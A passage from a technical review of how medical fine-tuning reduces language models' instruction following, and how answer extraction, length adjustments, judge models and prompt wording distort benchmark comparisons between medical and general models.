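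The OLMo-2 result is hard to explain. The starting checkpoint, OLMo-2-32B-SFT, came from the supervised fine-tuning stage, so there may have been no preference training to undo. But the checkpoint already followed instructions about as well as Apertus-8B, and the study includes no test of this explanation.

The models that improved most at medicine did not lose the most instruction following. OLMo-2's HealthBench score rose from 26.6% to 41.6%, and more than half of that gain remains after a correction for longer answers. Gemma 3's HealthBench score rose only from 55.4% to 56.2%, yet its IFEval score fell by 20 points.

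Some models also got worse at tasks other than instruction following. Both Apertus models fell by about 10 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. That test used likelihood scoring, so badly formatted responses could not have caused the fall. Gemma 3 rose from 60.4% to 63.2% on the same questions, which suggests that its loss was more specific to instruction following.

### Changing who writes the answers

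If part of the loss comes from imitating gpt-oss-120b, the loss should change when the models are trained on another model's answers. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B, a general model from Alibaba, answer the same questions, then retrained both Apertus models on those answers. They trained each 70-billion-parameter version twice. The table gives IFEval scores in percent.

| Model | Before medical training | After gpt-oss-120b's answers | After Qwen3.8-27B's answers |
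|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 70.1 | 38.6 | 49.5 |
| Apertus-70B, first run | 63.4 | 42.9 | 49.7 |
| Apertus-70B, second run | 63.4 | 41.4 | 49.4 |

Changing the teacher recovered about a third of the loss at both model sizes. The difference between teachers was 10.9 points for Apertus-8B (95% interval 6.3 to 15.3) and 6.8 points for the first run of Apertus-70B (95% interval 2.4 to 11.3). Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues conclude that part of the loss comes from the style of the teacher's answers.

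That reading is reasonable, but style was not the only thing that changed. Qwen3.8-27B wrote longer answers, which meant 68% more training steps, and about 9,000 more examples passed the filter. The smaller loss is more striking because more training on medical data might be expected to do more harm. The experiment shows that the answers affect how much instruction following the model loses, but it can't separate the effect of their length from that of their layout or wording.

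Switching had little effect on medical scores. Apertus-8B's average across four exam sets did not change. Apertus-70B's average was 1.9 points lower, mainly because of PubMedQA, but its HealthBench score was 1.2 points higher. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues recommend the Qwen3.8-27B version to users who care most about instruction following.

Two-thirds of the loss remained, with at least two possible causes: the training still contained no general requests, and Qwen3.8-27B's way of answering still differed from Apertus's. The MeditronFO study tried neither general replay nor having the starting model rewrite the answers, both of which helped in experiments by Shi and colleagues. It lists self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, as future work.

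### MedGemma's small loss

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also tested Google's MedGemma-27B, which scored 73.4% on IFEval. Its general counterpart, Gemma-3-27B, scored 74.7%, a difference well within measurement noise. The MeditronFO version of Gemma 3 scored 54.7%.

MedGemma avoided the loss without learning less medicine. On MedXpertQA, a difficult exam set that neither group used for training, Gemma 3 scored 16.9%, the MeditronFO version 18.4% and MedGemma 25.2%. MedGemma's medical training was not especially light either. Google used nearly 200,000 existing text questions and about 200,000 synthetic ones, compared with MeditronFO's 534,000 examples.

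The order of training is one likely reason. MeditronFO took a finished general model and trained it further on medicine alone. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report*, Google instead mixed medical data into Gemma 3's post-training, so MedGemma learned to follow instructions and answer medical questions during the same stage. Gemma-3-27B and MedGemma-27B may therefore share an earlier checkpoint, rather than one being trained from the other. Comparing them would then measure the effect of mixing medical data into post-training, not how much a finished model loses when it is trained further.

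The teacher model may also matter. If Gemma 3 and MedGemma learned from the same large model, the medical training answers would have been close to Gemma 3's own style. This is a guess, because Google does not name the teacher.

In the chest X-ray experiments, the smaller MedGemma-4B wrote reports closer in style to Gemma 3's after post-training than before, and further from the hospital reports in its medical data. Google therefore used the version without post-training for that test, because the scoring was sensitive to reporting style. This gives some support to the idea that post-training pulls a model back toward Gemma 3's usual way of answering, which hurt on this test but is probably useful elsewhere.

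Google also doesn't report the share of general material in post-training, which is the figure another developer would most need to reproduce the result. It is also unclear what data Google used for reinforcement learning. The table of training data lists the medical exam sets under that stage, but the description of the stage mentions only medical images with accompanying text.

Google's general tests for MedGemma were two sets of knowledge questions and one set of questions about images; the IFEval result came from outside Google. In its report, Google interprets the small declines on its tests as a sign that MedGemma suits work requiring instruction following, but those tests can't show this. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, scores on a similar knowledge test barely changed while IFEval scores fell sharply.

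The MedGemma figures also show why both models in a pair need the same test settings. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, Google lists 67.5% for Gemma-3-27B and 60.2% for MedGemma-27B, a gap of 7.3 points, but it took the Gemma figure from earlier published results. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues ran both models themselves and found a gap of 2.7 points. For this reason, Kanithi, Christophe and colleagues (2024) used uniform settings in *MEDIC*, a set of clinical and general tests for language models, and warned that their scores may differ from the developers'. They include IFEval to check that medical fine-tuning has not damaged more basic skills.

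### KMed, a medical model trained on its own responses

The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (KMed Team, NAVER, 2026) provides two more pairs. NAVER, a South Korean technology company, built KMed-31B from Gemma-4-31B and applied the same method to Qwen3.8-27B. The IFEval scores are again strict and prompt-level, averaged over ten runs.

The Gemma 4 model fell from 90.94% to 88.23%, a loss of 2.7 points or about 15 prompts. Qwen3.8-27B rose from 91.77% to 91.93%. Averaging over ten runs removes most of the randomness in the responses, but not the randomness in which 541 prompts are in the test, so even the Gemma 4 loss may be partly noise. The Qwen model also wrote out its reasoning before answering and the Gemma model did not, so the starting model is not the only difference between the two tests.

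NAVER's method avoids training the final model on answers written by another model. The team first made several specialist copies of the starting model, one for each kind of medical task. Most learned only through reinforcement learning, writing their own responses and receiving a reward when these matched the reference answer. A penalty discouraged each copy from drifting too far from the checkpoint where its run began. The exception was the specialist for health conversations, which first trained on 50,000 example responses from another model.

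A fresh copy of the starting model then learned from the specialists. It wrote its own response to each medical prompt, and the matching specialist helped determine which tokens to make more or less likely. In simplified form, the signal for a token v is

log q_s(v) − log q₀(v),

where q_s(v) is the specialist's probability for the token and q₀(v) is the probability from a model that was only pretrained. The signal is positive when the specialist favours the token more than the pretrained-only model does. NAVER's full version also subtracts the average signal across likely tokens and ignores the result when it conflicts with a direct comparison between the specialist and the model in training.

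This signal may help preserve instruction following. The specialists were trained from an instruction-tuned model, so the difference between them and a pretrained-only model reflects both general instruction tuning and medical training. Tokens that a general assistant would produce when following instructions well can therefore also receive a positive signal.

The low losses fit the findings of Li and colleagues, whose small medical model kept more of its general ability when it trained on text it had generated itself. But the losses don't prove that this training method is the reason they are low. NAVER reports IFEval only for the finished models, so there is no score for a version of KMed trained conventionally on the same material. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 also started with much higher IFEval scores than any of the MeditronFO starting models, and their instruction following may be harder to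 degrade.

None of these pairs includes an older medical model such as BioMistral or Med42. Those models could have lost more or less, and the scores here are a poor guide because they come from different starting models and training methods.

### Longer answers and shorter answers

The MeditronFO models and those of Shi and colleagues all follow instructions less well than their starting models, even though the MeditronFO models write longer answers than before and Shi and colleagues' models write much shorter ones. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), a general study of forgetting, standard fine-tuning also shortened Qwen3-4B's average response to IFEval prompts, from 1,721 to 572 characters.

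In each case the model's answers became more like its training answers, which were very short in the experiments of Shi and colleagues and much fuller in MeditronFO. The results therefore conflict only if length itself is the cause. A habit of writing longer answers can also break instructions, since a model that adds headings and closing advice may exceed a word limit or miss a required ending. This fits the earlier finding that failures rose when responses became much longer or much shorter.

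Departure from the original way of answering is consistent with the results in both groups, but answer length is a poor measure of that departure across the MeditronFO models. On a set of clinical cases, OLMo-2's answers were typically about 2.5 times as long after fine-tuning, yet it lost no instruction following. Apertus-70B's answers were only 1.2 times as long, and it lost 20.5 points. Answer length may have changed differently on IFEval prompts. The published scores also aren't broken down by type of instruction, so we can't tell whether the models whose answers grew longer mainly broke length limits or failed more widely.

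### Instruction following in health conversations

HealthBench's instruction-following criteria are closer to a medical model's usual work than IFEval's everyday tasks. On those criteria, two of the six MeditronFO models scored lower than their starting models, as judged by Gemma-4-31B. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues describe this as consistent with the fall in IFEval scores, but four models lost at least 17 points on IFEval, so at least two of them did not decline on HealthBench's criteria.

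KMed-31B lost 2.7 points on IFEval, but its instruction-following score on the Hard subset of HealthBench rose from 55.4% to 58.8%, according to the *KMed-31B Technical Report*. GPT-5-mini graded the HealthBench responses, so the absolute scores are not comparable with MeditronFO's.

One explanation is that medical training damages instruction following least on requests that resemble the training data. Health questions resemble that data more than a request for a letter without commas does. The scoring may also contribute, because IFEval fails a response for a single stray capital letter, whereas a grader judges each HealthBench criterion against a specific request. All six MeditronFO models improved on HealthBench overall, with the largest gains in completeness, so testing them only on health conversations could miss the loss measured by IFEval.

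## How scoring turns a formatting error into a wrong answer

IFEval tests instruction following directly, but exam scores also depend on it because a program must find the model's answer before marking it. A medical model that has become worse at using the required format can therefore lose marks for correct answers, while an improvement in formatting alone can raise a model's score without any gain in medical knowledge.

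### From the prompt to the score

Suppose a multiple-choice exam asks which organ produces insulin, and the correct option is B, the pancreas. An evaluation program gives the model the question and options and tells it to finish with the word "Answer" and a letter. The program then searches the response with an extraction rule, usually a regular expression (a pattern that describes the text to find). If the rule finds a letter, the program records 1 for B and 0 for any other letter. If the rule finds nothing, most programs also record 0. The exam score is the average of these values, so it doesn't distinguish wrong letters from responses where the rule found none.

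Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues scored the MeditronFO models' exam answers in two ways. The strict rule accepts only an option letter that follows the word "Answer". The lenient rules use that letter if there is one. Otherwise, they accept the last letter after a word such as "option" or "choice", a letter standing alone in bold or in parentheses, a lone letter on the last line, or the option whose wording appears last in the final 400 characters. The table applies both sets of rules to invented responses.

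| Response | Strict rule | Lenient rules |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer: B" | B, correct | B, correct |
| "The correct option is B." | Nothing found, scores 0 | B, correct |
| "Insulin comes from the pancreas." | Nothing found, scores 0 | B, correct |
| "Insulin comes from the pancreas, not the liver." | Nothing found, scores 0 | A, wrong |
| "Insulin comes from the islets of Langerhans." | Nothing found, scores 0 | Nothing found, scores 0 |

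The islets of Langerhans are part of the pancreas, so a doctor would probably accept all five responses. The strict rule credits one and the lenient rules credit three.

A correct answer can also be marked wrong after extraction, when the program compares it with the key. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of current Australian clinical policy, at first rejected "the entire limb" because the key had an underscore (entire_limb), and "2–6" because the key had a hyphen instead of a dash. Its developers rewrote eleven such questions to list the permitted answers in the prompt, then reran every model. On the last nine they rewrote, the number of cases in which a model was wrong both with and without seeing the relevant policy fell from 107 to 16. Fixing the scoring problem probably doesn't account for the whole fall, because listing the permitted answers also makes a question easier.

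Losses at this second stage can be large even when the program can read almost every response. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) told 36 general models to end with "Final answer:" followed by their answer, and scored the responses with regular expressions. They compared the results with labels from a large judge model, which agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. On multiple-choice tests, the regular expressions understated the accuracy of Qwen-3 32B by 23.8 points, which lowered its ranking by about 18 places. Unreadable responses explained only 0.5 of those points, and the rest came from answers that the program extracted but wrongly rejected. On mathematics, however, 29.0 of the 30.4 points that Llama-3 70B lost came from responses the program could not read.

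### The arithmetic of unreadable answers

Let r be the share of responses that the program can read, and a the accuracy among those responses. If unreadable responses score zero, the exam score is

S = r × a.

Some of the unreadable responses may contain correct answers. If u is the unknown share of them that do, the model's true accuracy is

T = r × a + (1 − r) × u.

Since u lies between 0 and 1, T lies between S and S + (1 − r), a range as wide as the unparsed share, 1 − r. The range holds only if the program grades every readable answer correctly, and the Qwen-3 result shows that it doesn't always do so.

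Suppose a general model gives readable responses 99% of the time (r = 0.99) and gets 70% of those right (a = 0.70), while a medical model has r = 0.88 and a = 0.75. With unreadable responses marked wrong, the general model scores 69.3% and the medical model 66.0%. But some of the unreadable responses may be right, so the general model's true accuracy could be anywhere from 69.3% to 70.3%, and the medical model's from 66% to 78%. The medical model is certainly more accurate if more than 36% of its unreadable responses are right, and certainly less accurate if fewer than 27.5% are, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

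The difference between two scores also splits exactly into two parts:

change in S = (change in r × average a) + (change in a × average r),

where each average is taken over the two models. In the example, the medical model loses 8.0 points because fewer of its responses are readable and gains 4.7 because more of its readable responses are right. The second part describes medical ability only if the readable questions are a fair sample.

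The unreadable responses may not be as accurate as the readable ones. Suppose the exam has 100 questions, the medical model answers the 12 hardest unreadably, and only two of those 12 responses are correct. The model still gets 66 of the other 88 right, so a, its accuracy on readable responses, is still 75%. Its true accuracy is 68%, below the general model's, although comparing a alone would put it five points ahead. This could easily happen if long, difficult questions lead the model into long responses that never reach a clear answer.

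The few descriptions of unreadable responses suggest that many have problems beyond formatting. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), researchers checked 500 responses by hand and found that the software had failed to extract an answer from 1.3% of them. Of these failures, 47% gave several contradictory answers, 31% buried the answer in thousands of tokens, and 22% were faults such as endless repetition of a character. The researchers left these responses out of the accuracy figures because they considered them genuine failures of the models. That seems to be a reason to include them, since leaving out a model's genuine failures raises its score. The study tested general models on mathematics, so the mix may be different for medical models.

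Benchmarks handle such responses differently. *JMed48k* (2026), built from Japanese licensing exams for health professions, counts them as wrong. This keeps the number of questions the same for every model and stops a model from raising its accuracy by not answering hard questions. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026), which tests judgements about bias in medical studies, retries malformed responses and scores only the responses that end up valid. The number of valid responses ranged from 554 to 626 across models, so the models were not all scored on the same trials. The first policy reports S and the second reports a. A reader who doesn't know which policy a benchmark uses can't tell whether a low score might come from formatting errors or whether a high score excludes them.

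When very few of a model's responses are readable, neither scoring policy gives a good estimate of its accuracy. *Beyond Medical Diagnostics* (2026) tested models that read scans on questions about the size and position of organs and tumours. On multiple-choice questions, the software could read 99.85% of the responses from MedGemma-4B but only 15.97% of those from HuatuoGPT-Vision, another medical model. If unreadable responses counted as wrong, HuatuoGPT-Vision could not have scored above 16%, and its true accuracy could lie anywhere within a range 84 points wide. On questions that asked for a volume, the benchmark averaged only the readable answers, and HuatuoGPT-Vision had none. General models gave more readable responses on the whole. On the multiple-choice questions, all the responses from most general models were readable, but only 50.25% of those from GLM-4.1V-9B were. The figures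 don't show the effect of medical training because they don't compare medical models with the models they were trained from.

### Marking the MeditronFO models again

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues do have such pairs, and they scored the same exam responses under both the strict and lenient rules. The changes below are averages over MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and MedXpertQA.

| Starting model | Unparsed share before → after medical training (%) | Change under strict rule (points) | Change under lenient rules (points) |
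|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 2.7 → 0.1 | +5.28 | +4.86 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 6.4 → 0.6 | +4.92 | +1.66 |
| Apertus-8B | 1.0 → 0.1 | +3.32 | +3.20 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.0 → 0.1 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 0.3 → 0.1 | +0.17 | +0.11 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 2.3 → 4.2 | −0.15 | +1.70 |

The choice of scoring rule makes less than half a point of difference for four of the six models, but it matters more for OLMo-2 and EuroLLM-9B. Under the strict rule, medical training appears to have helped OLMo-2 a great deal and EuroLLM-9B not at all. Under the lenient rules, the two models improved by almost the same amount, and both improvements are statistically significant.

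PubMedQA shows the two effects most clearly. After medical fine-tuning, EuroLLM-9B's score fell by 7.9 points as its unparsed share rose from 0 to 7.8%. By the formula above, about 5.7 points of that fall come from having fewer readable responses and 2.2 from lower accuracy among the readable ones. Even if every unreadable response were correct, the medical model's accuracy would be 73.8%, slightly below its starting model's 73.9%. Formatting could therefore account for almost all of the fall, but the medical model can't have improved on this test. EuroLLM-9B's average gain under lenient marking must come from the other three exams.

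With OLMo-2, the change went in the other direction. The strict rule could not parse 9.8% of the starting model's PubMedQA responses but parsed all of the medical model's. The score rose from 71.0% to 76.9%, but accuracy among parseable responses fell from 78.7% to 76.9%, and the starting model's true accuracy could have been as high as 80.8%. Medical training may have helped OLMo-2 on PubMedQA only by teaching it how to finish an answer, which it practiced often because the training was mostly on multiple-choice questions.

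Some developers explicitly reward readable output. In *MedVision* (2025), which tests and trains models to take measurements from medical images, the reinforcement learning reward includes separate credit for following the required output structure. A value that the software cannot parse earns nothing for accuracy. This training should raise both the share of readable outputs (r) and their accuracy (a), so a score that combines the two can't show how much of the improvement comes from better measurement.

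Scores on general tests can be misleading in the same way. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues scored MMLU-Pro with a standard evaluation program that accepts only the phrase "the answer is" followed by a letter in parentheses. The last column of the table shows each score divided by the share of answers the program could read.

| Starting model | Unparsed share before → after (%) | MMLU-Pro score before → after (%) | Accuracy among readable responses before → after (%) |
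|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B | 40.7 → 2.0 | 31.8 → 48.0 | 53.6 → 49.0 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 23.3 → 11.8 | 27.6 → 31.1 | 36.0 → 35.3 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 5.8 → 3.9 | 41.8 → 45.1 | 44.4 → 46.9 |
| Apertus-8B | 11.9 → 10.1 | 34.2 → 34.5 | 38.8 → 38.4 |
| Apertus-70B | 13.8 → 5.3 | 43.2 → 41.1 | 50.1 → 43.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.5 → 3.8 | 65.3 → 62.9 | 66.3 → 65.4 |

EuroLLM-22B gained 16.2 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, after training only on medical data. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues attribute most of the MMLU-Pro gains to answer format and don't treat them as evidence of better general knowledge. Four of the six scores rose, but accuracy among the responses the scoring program could read rose only for OLMo-2. The program could not read two-fifths of the responses from EuroLLM-22B's starting model, so the true change for EuroLLM-22B could be anywhere from a loss of 24.5 points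 to a gain of 18.2.

On the medical exams, however, the strict rule failed to parse only 0.3% of that starting model's responses. The share of unparsed responses therefore depends on the combination of model, prompt and extraction rule, and a model that often breaks the expected format on one test may almost always follow it on another.

MedGemma-27B scored 62.6% on MMLU-Pro in the same tests, 2.7 points below Gemma-3-27B, but 5.5% of its responses were unreadable. Among readable responses, its accuracy was 66.2%, compared with 66.3% for Gemma 3. Formatting errors, rather than a loss of general knowledge, could therefore explain the entire gap in raw scores, although the two models' readable responses cover different sets of questions.

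### Letting a model read the answer

Lenient scoring rules recover some correct answers but introduce other errors. In the earlier scurvy question, vitamin C was option B, so a rule that accepts any lone letter could score "vitamin C" as option C. *Beyond Medical Diagnostics* first looks for "Answer:" and a letter, then falls back on any valid option letter standing alone, in upper or lower case. Taken literally, that fallback would count the "a" in "a large tumour" as option A.

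*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses a narrower fallback, which accepts a single letter only when it is the entire first line of the response. This fallback recovered 4.3% of 345,600 responses to multiple-choice questions in several languages and left 1.5% unreadable. Slightly more lenient scoring can therefore recover most unreadable answers when models already use the format most of the time.

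A second language model can handle wording that the scoring rules don't cover. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), a small model reads the question and the response and identifies which letter the response chose, and a program then compares that letter with the key. Other evaluators use a judge model, which is also given the key and decides whether the response is correct, so it could credit an answer such as "the islets of Langerhans."

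Judges also make mistakes. The multilingual study first planned to use one for all its tests, but returned to extracting letters for the multiple-choice questions after human checks showed that the judge gave too much credit on them. One possible reason is that a judge with the answer key can find the correct option in a response that discusses several without choosing one. Generous judging would raise the score of a medical model that has started to ramble, while strict extraction would lower it.

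The size of the judge also matters. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared methods on MMLU, regular expressions gave the right verdict on 88.1% of responses, a 14-billion-parameter judge on 98.6%, and a 0.6-billion-parameter judge from the same family on 50.2%. They then trained a 210-million-parameter model only to decide whether an answer matches the key. It reached 98.5% and takes far less compute to run than a large judge.

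They also tried using this small model only when the regular expression found nothing. On multiple-choice tests, that raised the share of correct verdicts from 88.8% to only 90.5%, compared with 97.7% when the small model marked everything. Most of the errors were in responses where the regular expression had found an answer, so the fallback never checked them. MeditronFO's lenient rules have the same limitation. They keep any letter that the strict rule has found, so its results correct for missing answers but not for misread ones.

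The choice of scoring method can also hide a format problem from a model's own developers. The *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) technical report used judge models for its evaluations, after comparing judges and regular expressions with 1,200 human annotations. Judge models are a sensible way to measure knowledge, but a developer who relies on them would have little reason to notice that another program can't read 40.7% of the model's MMLU-Pro answers.

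Strict extraction is still useful because hospital software that expects a letter or a valid JSON record will fail on the same responses that the evaluation program rejects. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) therefore ranks models by strict scores alone. It applies lenient parsing separately to find out why a response failed, and never changes the score when this parsing recovers an answer.

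### Scoring without a written answer

Likelihood scoring avoids extraction altogether. The program gives the model the question x and calculates how probable each option would be as the continuation. If option k consists of tokens o₁ to o_n, its score is

Σ log p(o_j | x, o₁, …, o_{j−1}), summed over the option's tokens,

and the program takes the option with the highest score as the model's answer. When the options are single letters, the sum has one term, and the program only has to compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D.

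Likelihood scoring gets an answer to every question, so r is always 1. This removes formatting errors from the score but also hides them. Suppose that, on the insulin question, a model gives B a probability of 2%, A 1%, and C and D 0.5% each. The remaining 96% goes to words that would begin a sentence. Likelihood scoring marks B as correct, just as it would for a model that gave B 90%. In use, the first model would rarely begin with an answer letter, and its eventual answer might be right, wrong or unreadable. The method also doesn't let models reason in writing before they answer, which can put those that depend on such reasoning at a disadvantage.

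In the experiments of Shi and colleagues, MMLU scores barely moved while scores on the written tests fell sharply. Likelihood scoring probably explains part of this difference, but the written tests also measure other abilities, including programming and mathematics. Scoring the same MMLU questions by likelihood and by written answer would separate the effect of the scoring method from the effect of the subject. Likelihood scores can still fall when a model has changed in other ways, as both Apertus models' scores did on school science questions.

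When the options are phrases of different lengths, the formula favours short ones, because each extra token usually lowers the total. Many programs divide by the length to correct for this, which can introduce a different bias. Suppose two options begin with the same four tokens, whose log-probabilities add up to −2.0. The first option ends with one more token at −1.0, for a total of −3.0 and an average of −0.60. The second ends with two more tokens that add −1.2, for a total of −3.2 and an average of −0.53. A program that compares averages picks the second option, even though the first is more probable.

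Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in one of their tests, in which a judge model compares two answers to a clinical case. They averaged the log-probabilities of three possible verdicts that begin with the same JSON text and differ in length. The weakness seems to have done little harm here, since verdicts that the judge wrote out agreed with clinicians about as well as the averaged scores did (a kappa of 0.587 against 0.583, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

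Constrained decoding lets the model write but blocks any token that would break the format. If A is the set of tokens allowed at some position, the program replaces the model's probability p(t) for each allowed token with

p(t) / Σ p(s), summed over all tokens s in A,

and sets every other probability to zero. If the only allowed tokens are the four letters and the model must answer at once, the most probable choice is the same one that likelihood scoring would pick. A developer can also let the model reason freely and constrain only the last line, or require valid JSON throughout.

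The output is then always readable, but the forced letter can differ from what the model would otherwise have answered. When *JMed48k* removed the images from questions that needed them, GPT-5 models sometimes returned valid JSON with an empty answer list and a note in Japanese that the figure was missing. The benchmark scores this as wrong, although in a clinic it would be a better reply than a guess. If the program had allowed only option letters, these models would have had to guess, and some guesses would have earned marks.

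*Comparative analysis of generative LLMs for labeling entities in clinical notes* (del Moral-González, Gómez-Adorno and Ramos-Flores, 2025) tested how well six general models found diseases, symptoms and procedures in 90 clinical cases. The study requested a format but did not enforce it, and scored the same outputs in two ways. The first method searched for the terms anywhere in the text, while the second read only correctly formatted entries. When asked for JSON, Code Llama had an F1 of 0.318 by the first method and 0 by the second, and the software could read an entry in only 16% of its outputs. The second method also required each term to be in the right category, so a correctly formatted entry could still be wrong, and format was not the only difference between the methods.

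Mixtral produced readable JSON for 98% of the cases, but it found fewer of the terms than when the prompt didn't specify a format. Its F1 by the first method was 0.321 with the JSON request and 0.595 without it. The JSON prompt was also longer and worded differently, so the format may not fully explain the drop. Still, if an evaluator requires a format that a medical model handles badly, the answers may be readable but worse than those the model would give without that requirement.

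### Length in graded answers

Open-ended tests don't ask for an option letter, but the form of an answer can still affect its score. *Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models* (2026) sorted 11,909 faulty open-ended responses from ten leading models on MedBench, a Chinese medical benchmark. Missing content was the most common fault, at 39.7%, and wrong format accounted for 11%. Content and format errors can be hard to separate. In the study's example of a format error, a model correctly named fragile X syndrome as the disease but left out the quotation marks the prompt had asked for and listed a gene under a heading the prompt had not offered. The extra heading is at least partly a content error.

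Answer length affects scores on tests such as HealthBench, much as the share of unparsed answers does on exams. A response that covers more material has more chances to meet the grader's criteria. All six MeditronFO models wrote longer answers after medical training, and four of them gained 18.8 to 31.6 points on completeness. Communication quality scores fell for four of the six.

To see how much length contributed, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues applied a correction from OpenAI's published evaluation code. For an answer of L characters it is

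adjusted score = score − 1.47 × (L − 2,000) / 500,

so answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points and longer ones lose them. Apertus-70B's answers averaged 3,250 characters before medical training and 5,061 after it. The correction takes 3.7 points from the first score and 9.0 from the second, which reduces the gain from 10.0 points to 4.6.

| Starting model | Extra characters per answer after medical training | HealthBench change (points) | Change after length adjustment (points) |
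|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 3,380 | +16.1 | +6.1 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 2,509 | +15.3 | +8.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 2,030 | +15.0 | +9.1 |
| Apertus-70B | 1,810 | +10.0 | +4.6 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 2,301 | +3.5 | −3.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 760 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

About half of the gain remains after the adjustment for the four models that improved most, and it is still statistically significant for each. The two smallest gains become significant losses. Among medical models, the MeditronFO version of Gemma 3 scored 1.4 points higher than MedGemma-27B, which writes shorter answers, but 2.2 points lower after the adjustment.

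The adjusted scores are not necessarily correct, because the correction penalizes every extra character equally, whether it belongs to advice on when to call an ambulance or to a repeated paragraph. Some of the starting models also wrote very short answers, which may have left out things a patient needed to know. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues present the adjustment as a sensitivity check, and it suggests that length explains a substantial part of the gains, but probably not all of them.

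The score also depends on the grader. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had two models grade the same answers from gpt-oss-120b. Gemma-4-31B gave them 59.9% and Qwen3-30B-A3B gave them 69.3%, a difference almost as large as the change in Apertus-70B's score from medical training. Gemma-4-31B, which graded the MeditronFO results, agreed with physicians slightly better than the physicians agreed with one another.

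Judge models favor longer answers in some comparisons but not in others. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had judge models choose between a medical model's answer and its starting model's answer on 516 clinical cases, and checked whether the preference grew with the difference in length. It did for OLMo-2 and EuroLLM-22B under both judges they examined. Preference and length were almost unrelated for Apertus-70B and Gemma 3. The relationship was slightly negative for EuroLLM-9B, so the judges tended to choose the medical model's answers less often when they were much longer than the starting model's.

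## How prompts and the choice of opponent change the result

Even when software can read every answer, a comparison between a medical model and a general model can mislead. The prompt may suit one model better, and the two may differ in more than medical training.

### How much wording matters

For *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings* (2024), Ceballos Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues hired twenty medical professionals to write instructions for sixteen tasks on hospital notes. They kept the instructions from the twelve who finished every task and wrote usable ones. Ten tasks were yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had diabetes or would die in hospital. The other six asked for a list, such as the drugs named in a note. They then tested seven models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, three of them medical, on each task with all twelve wordings.

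For the yes-or-no tasks, the software used a form of likelihood scoring, comparing the probabilities that the model gave to the permitted labels as its first token. Unreadable answers therefore can't explain any difference between wordings. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The gap between a model's scores with the best and worst wordings reached 0.6 on some tasks, so the worst wording scored 0.4 or below, no better than guessing. On the list tasks, where the software had to parse the output, the gap reached 0.4 in F1.

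Part of this range is noise. Five of the yes-or-no tasks had only 86 test patients, and the gap between the highest and lowest of twelve scores exaggerates the effect of chance. Even so, skill at writing prompts is unlikely to solve the problem for clinicians, because only about half of the twelve prompt writers beat the median wording with any consistency, and experience with language models did not fully explain who did.

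The results from Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues are more mixed than their description of medical models as especially brittle. Clinical Camel, a medical model built on Llama 2, fits that description. With its best instruction, it reached the highest score of any model on the drug-listing task, but it also had the lowest median and the widest spread. Asclepius, a model trained on synthetic clinical notes, seemed to vary least of all the models across the list tasks.

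Larger, general-purpose models are also sensitive to wording. *State of What Art?* (2024) found large changes in OpenAI models' scores between nearly identical instructions, and scoring the models on many paraphrases instead of the benchmark's original wording often changed their ranking. Instruction tuning doesn't reliably reduce this sensitivity. *POSIX* (2024) compared chat models with their pretrained-only versions and found that the chat models were mostly less sensitive to a changed question template on MMLU, but tended to be more sensitive to other changes, especially on open-ended requests. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) still treats the problem as unsolved and looks for a mathematical explanation. These papers are better evidence that the problem is widespread than of how large it is in the strongest current models.

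### Choosing a prompt for each model

Suppose a developer tries many prompts on a medical model, keeps the best one and uses it for the general model too. The medical model's lead is then too large by

(general model's score with its own best prompt) − (general model's score with the shared prompt).

This quantity can't be negative, so the error can only favour the medical model. If the evaluator tunes the prompt on the general model instead, the error can only favour the general model.

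Jeong and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing a prompt for each model separately. They compared ten medical models with the exact models they were built from on 22 sets of text questions, eight of them based on clinical notes. For each model and question set, they drew ten prompt formats at random and added a default format written by hand. The formats meant the same thing but differed in details such as capital letters, the punctuation after "Question", and whether the option letters were in brackets. They also drew ten sets of three worked examples. They tried all 110 combinations on up to 500 validation questions and used the most accurate one for the test. When the prompt contained no examples, they chose only among the eleven formats. If a medical model's developers had published a complete format for such questions, as BioMistral's had, Jeong and colleagues used that format and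 varied only the examples.

They counted a win or a loss only when the difference in accuracy was statistically significant, and otherwise recorded a tie.

Clinical Camel's 70-billion-parameter version shows how much a shared prompt can matter. On medical knowledge questions with three examples, when each model had its own prompt, it beat its starting model on none of the question sets and lost on 36.4%. When both models used the prompt chosen for Clinical Camel, it won on 54.5% and lost on none. For one set of clinical knowledge questions, the two chosen prompts had the same instruction and option layout, and apart from the worked examples, they differed mainly in the headings. Clinical Camel did best with "Question" between double asterisks and followed by an equals sign, and its starting model did best with three hash signs before the word and a colon after it.

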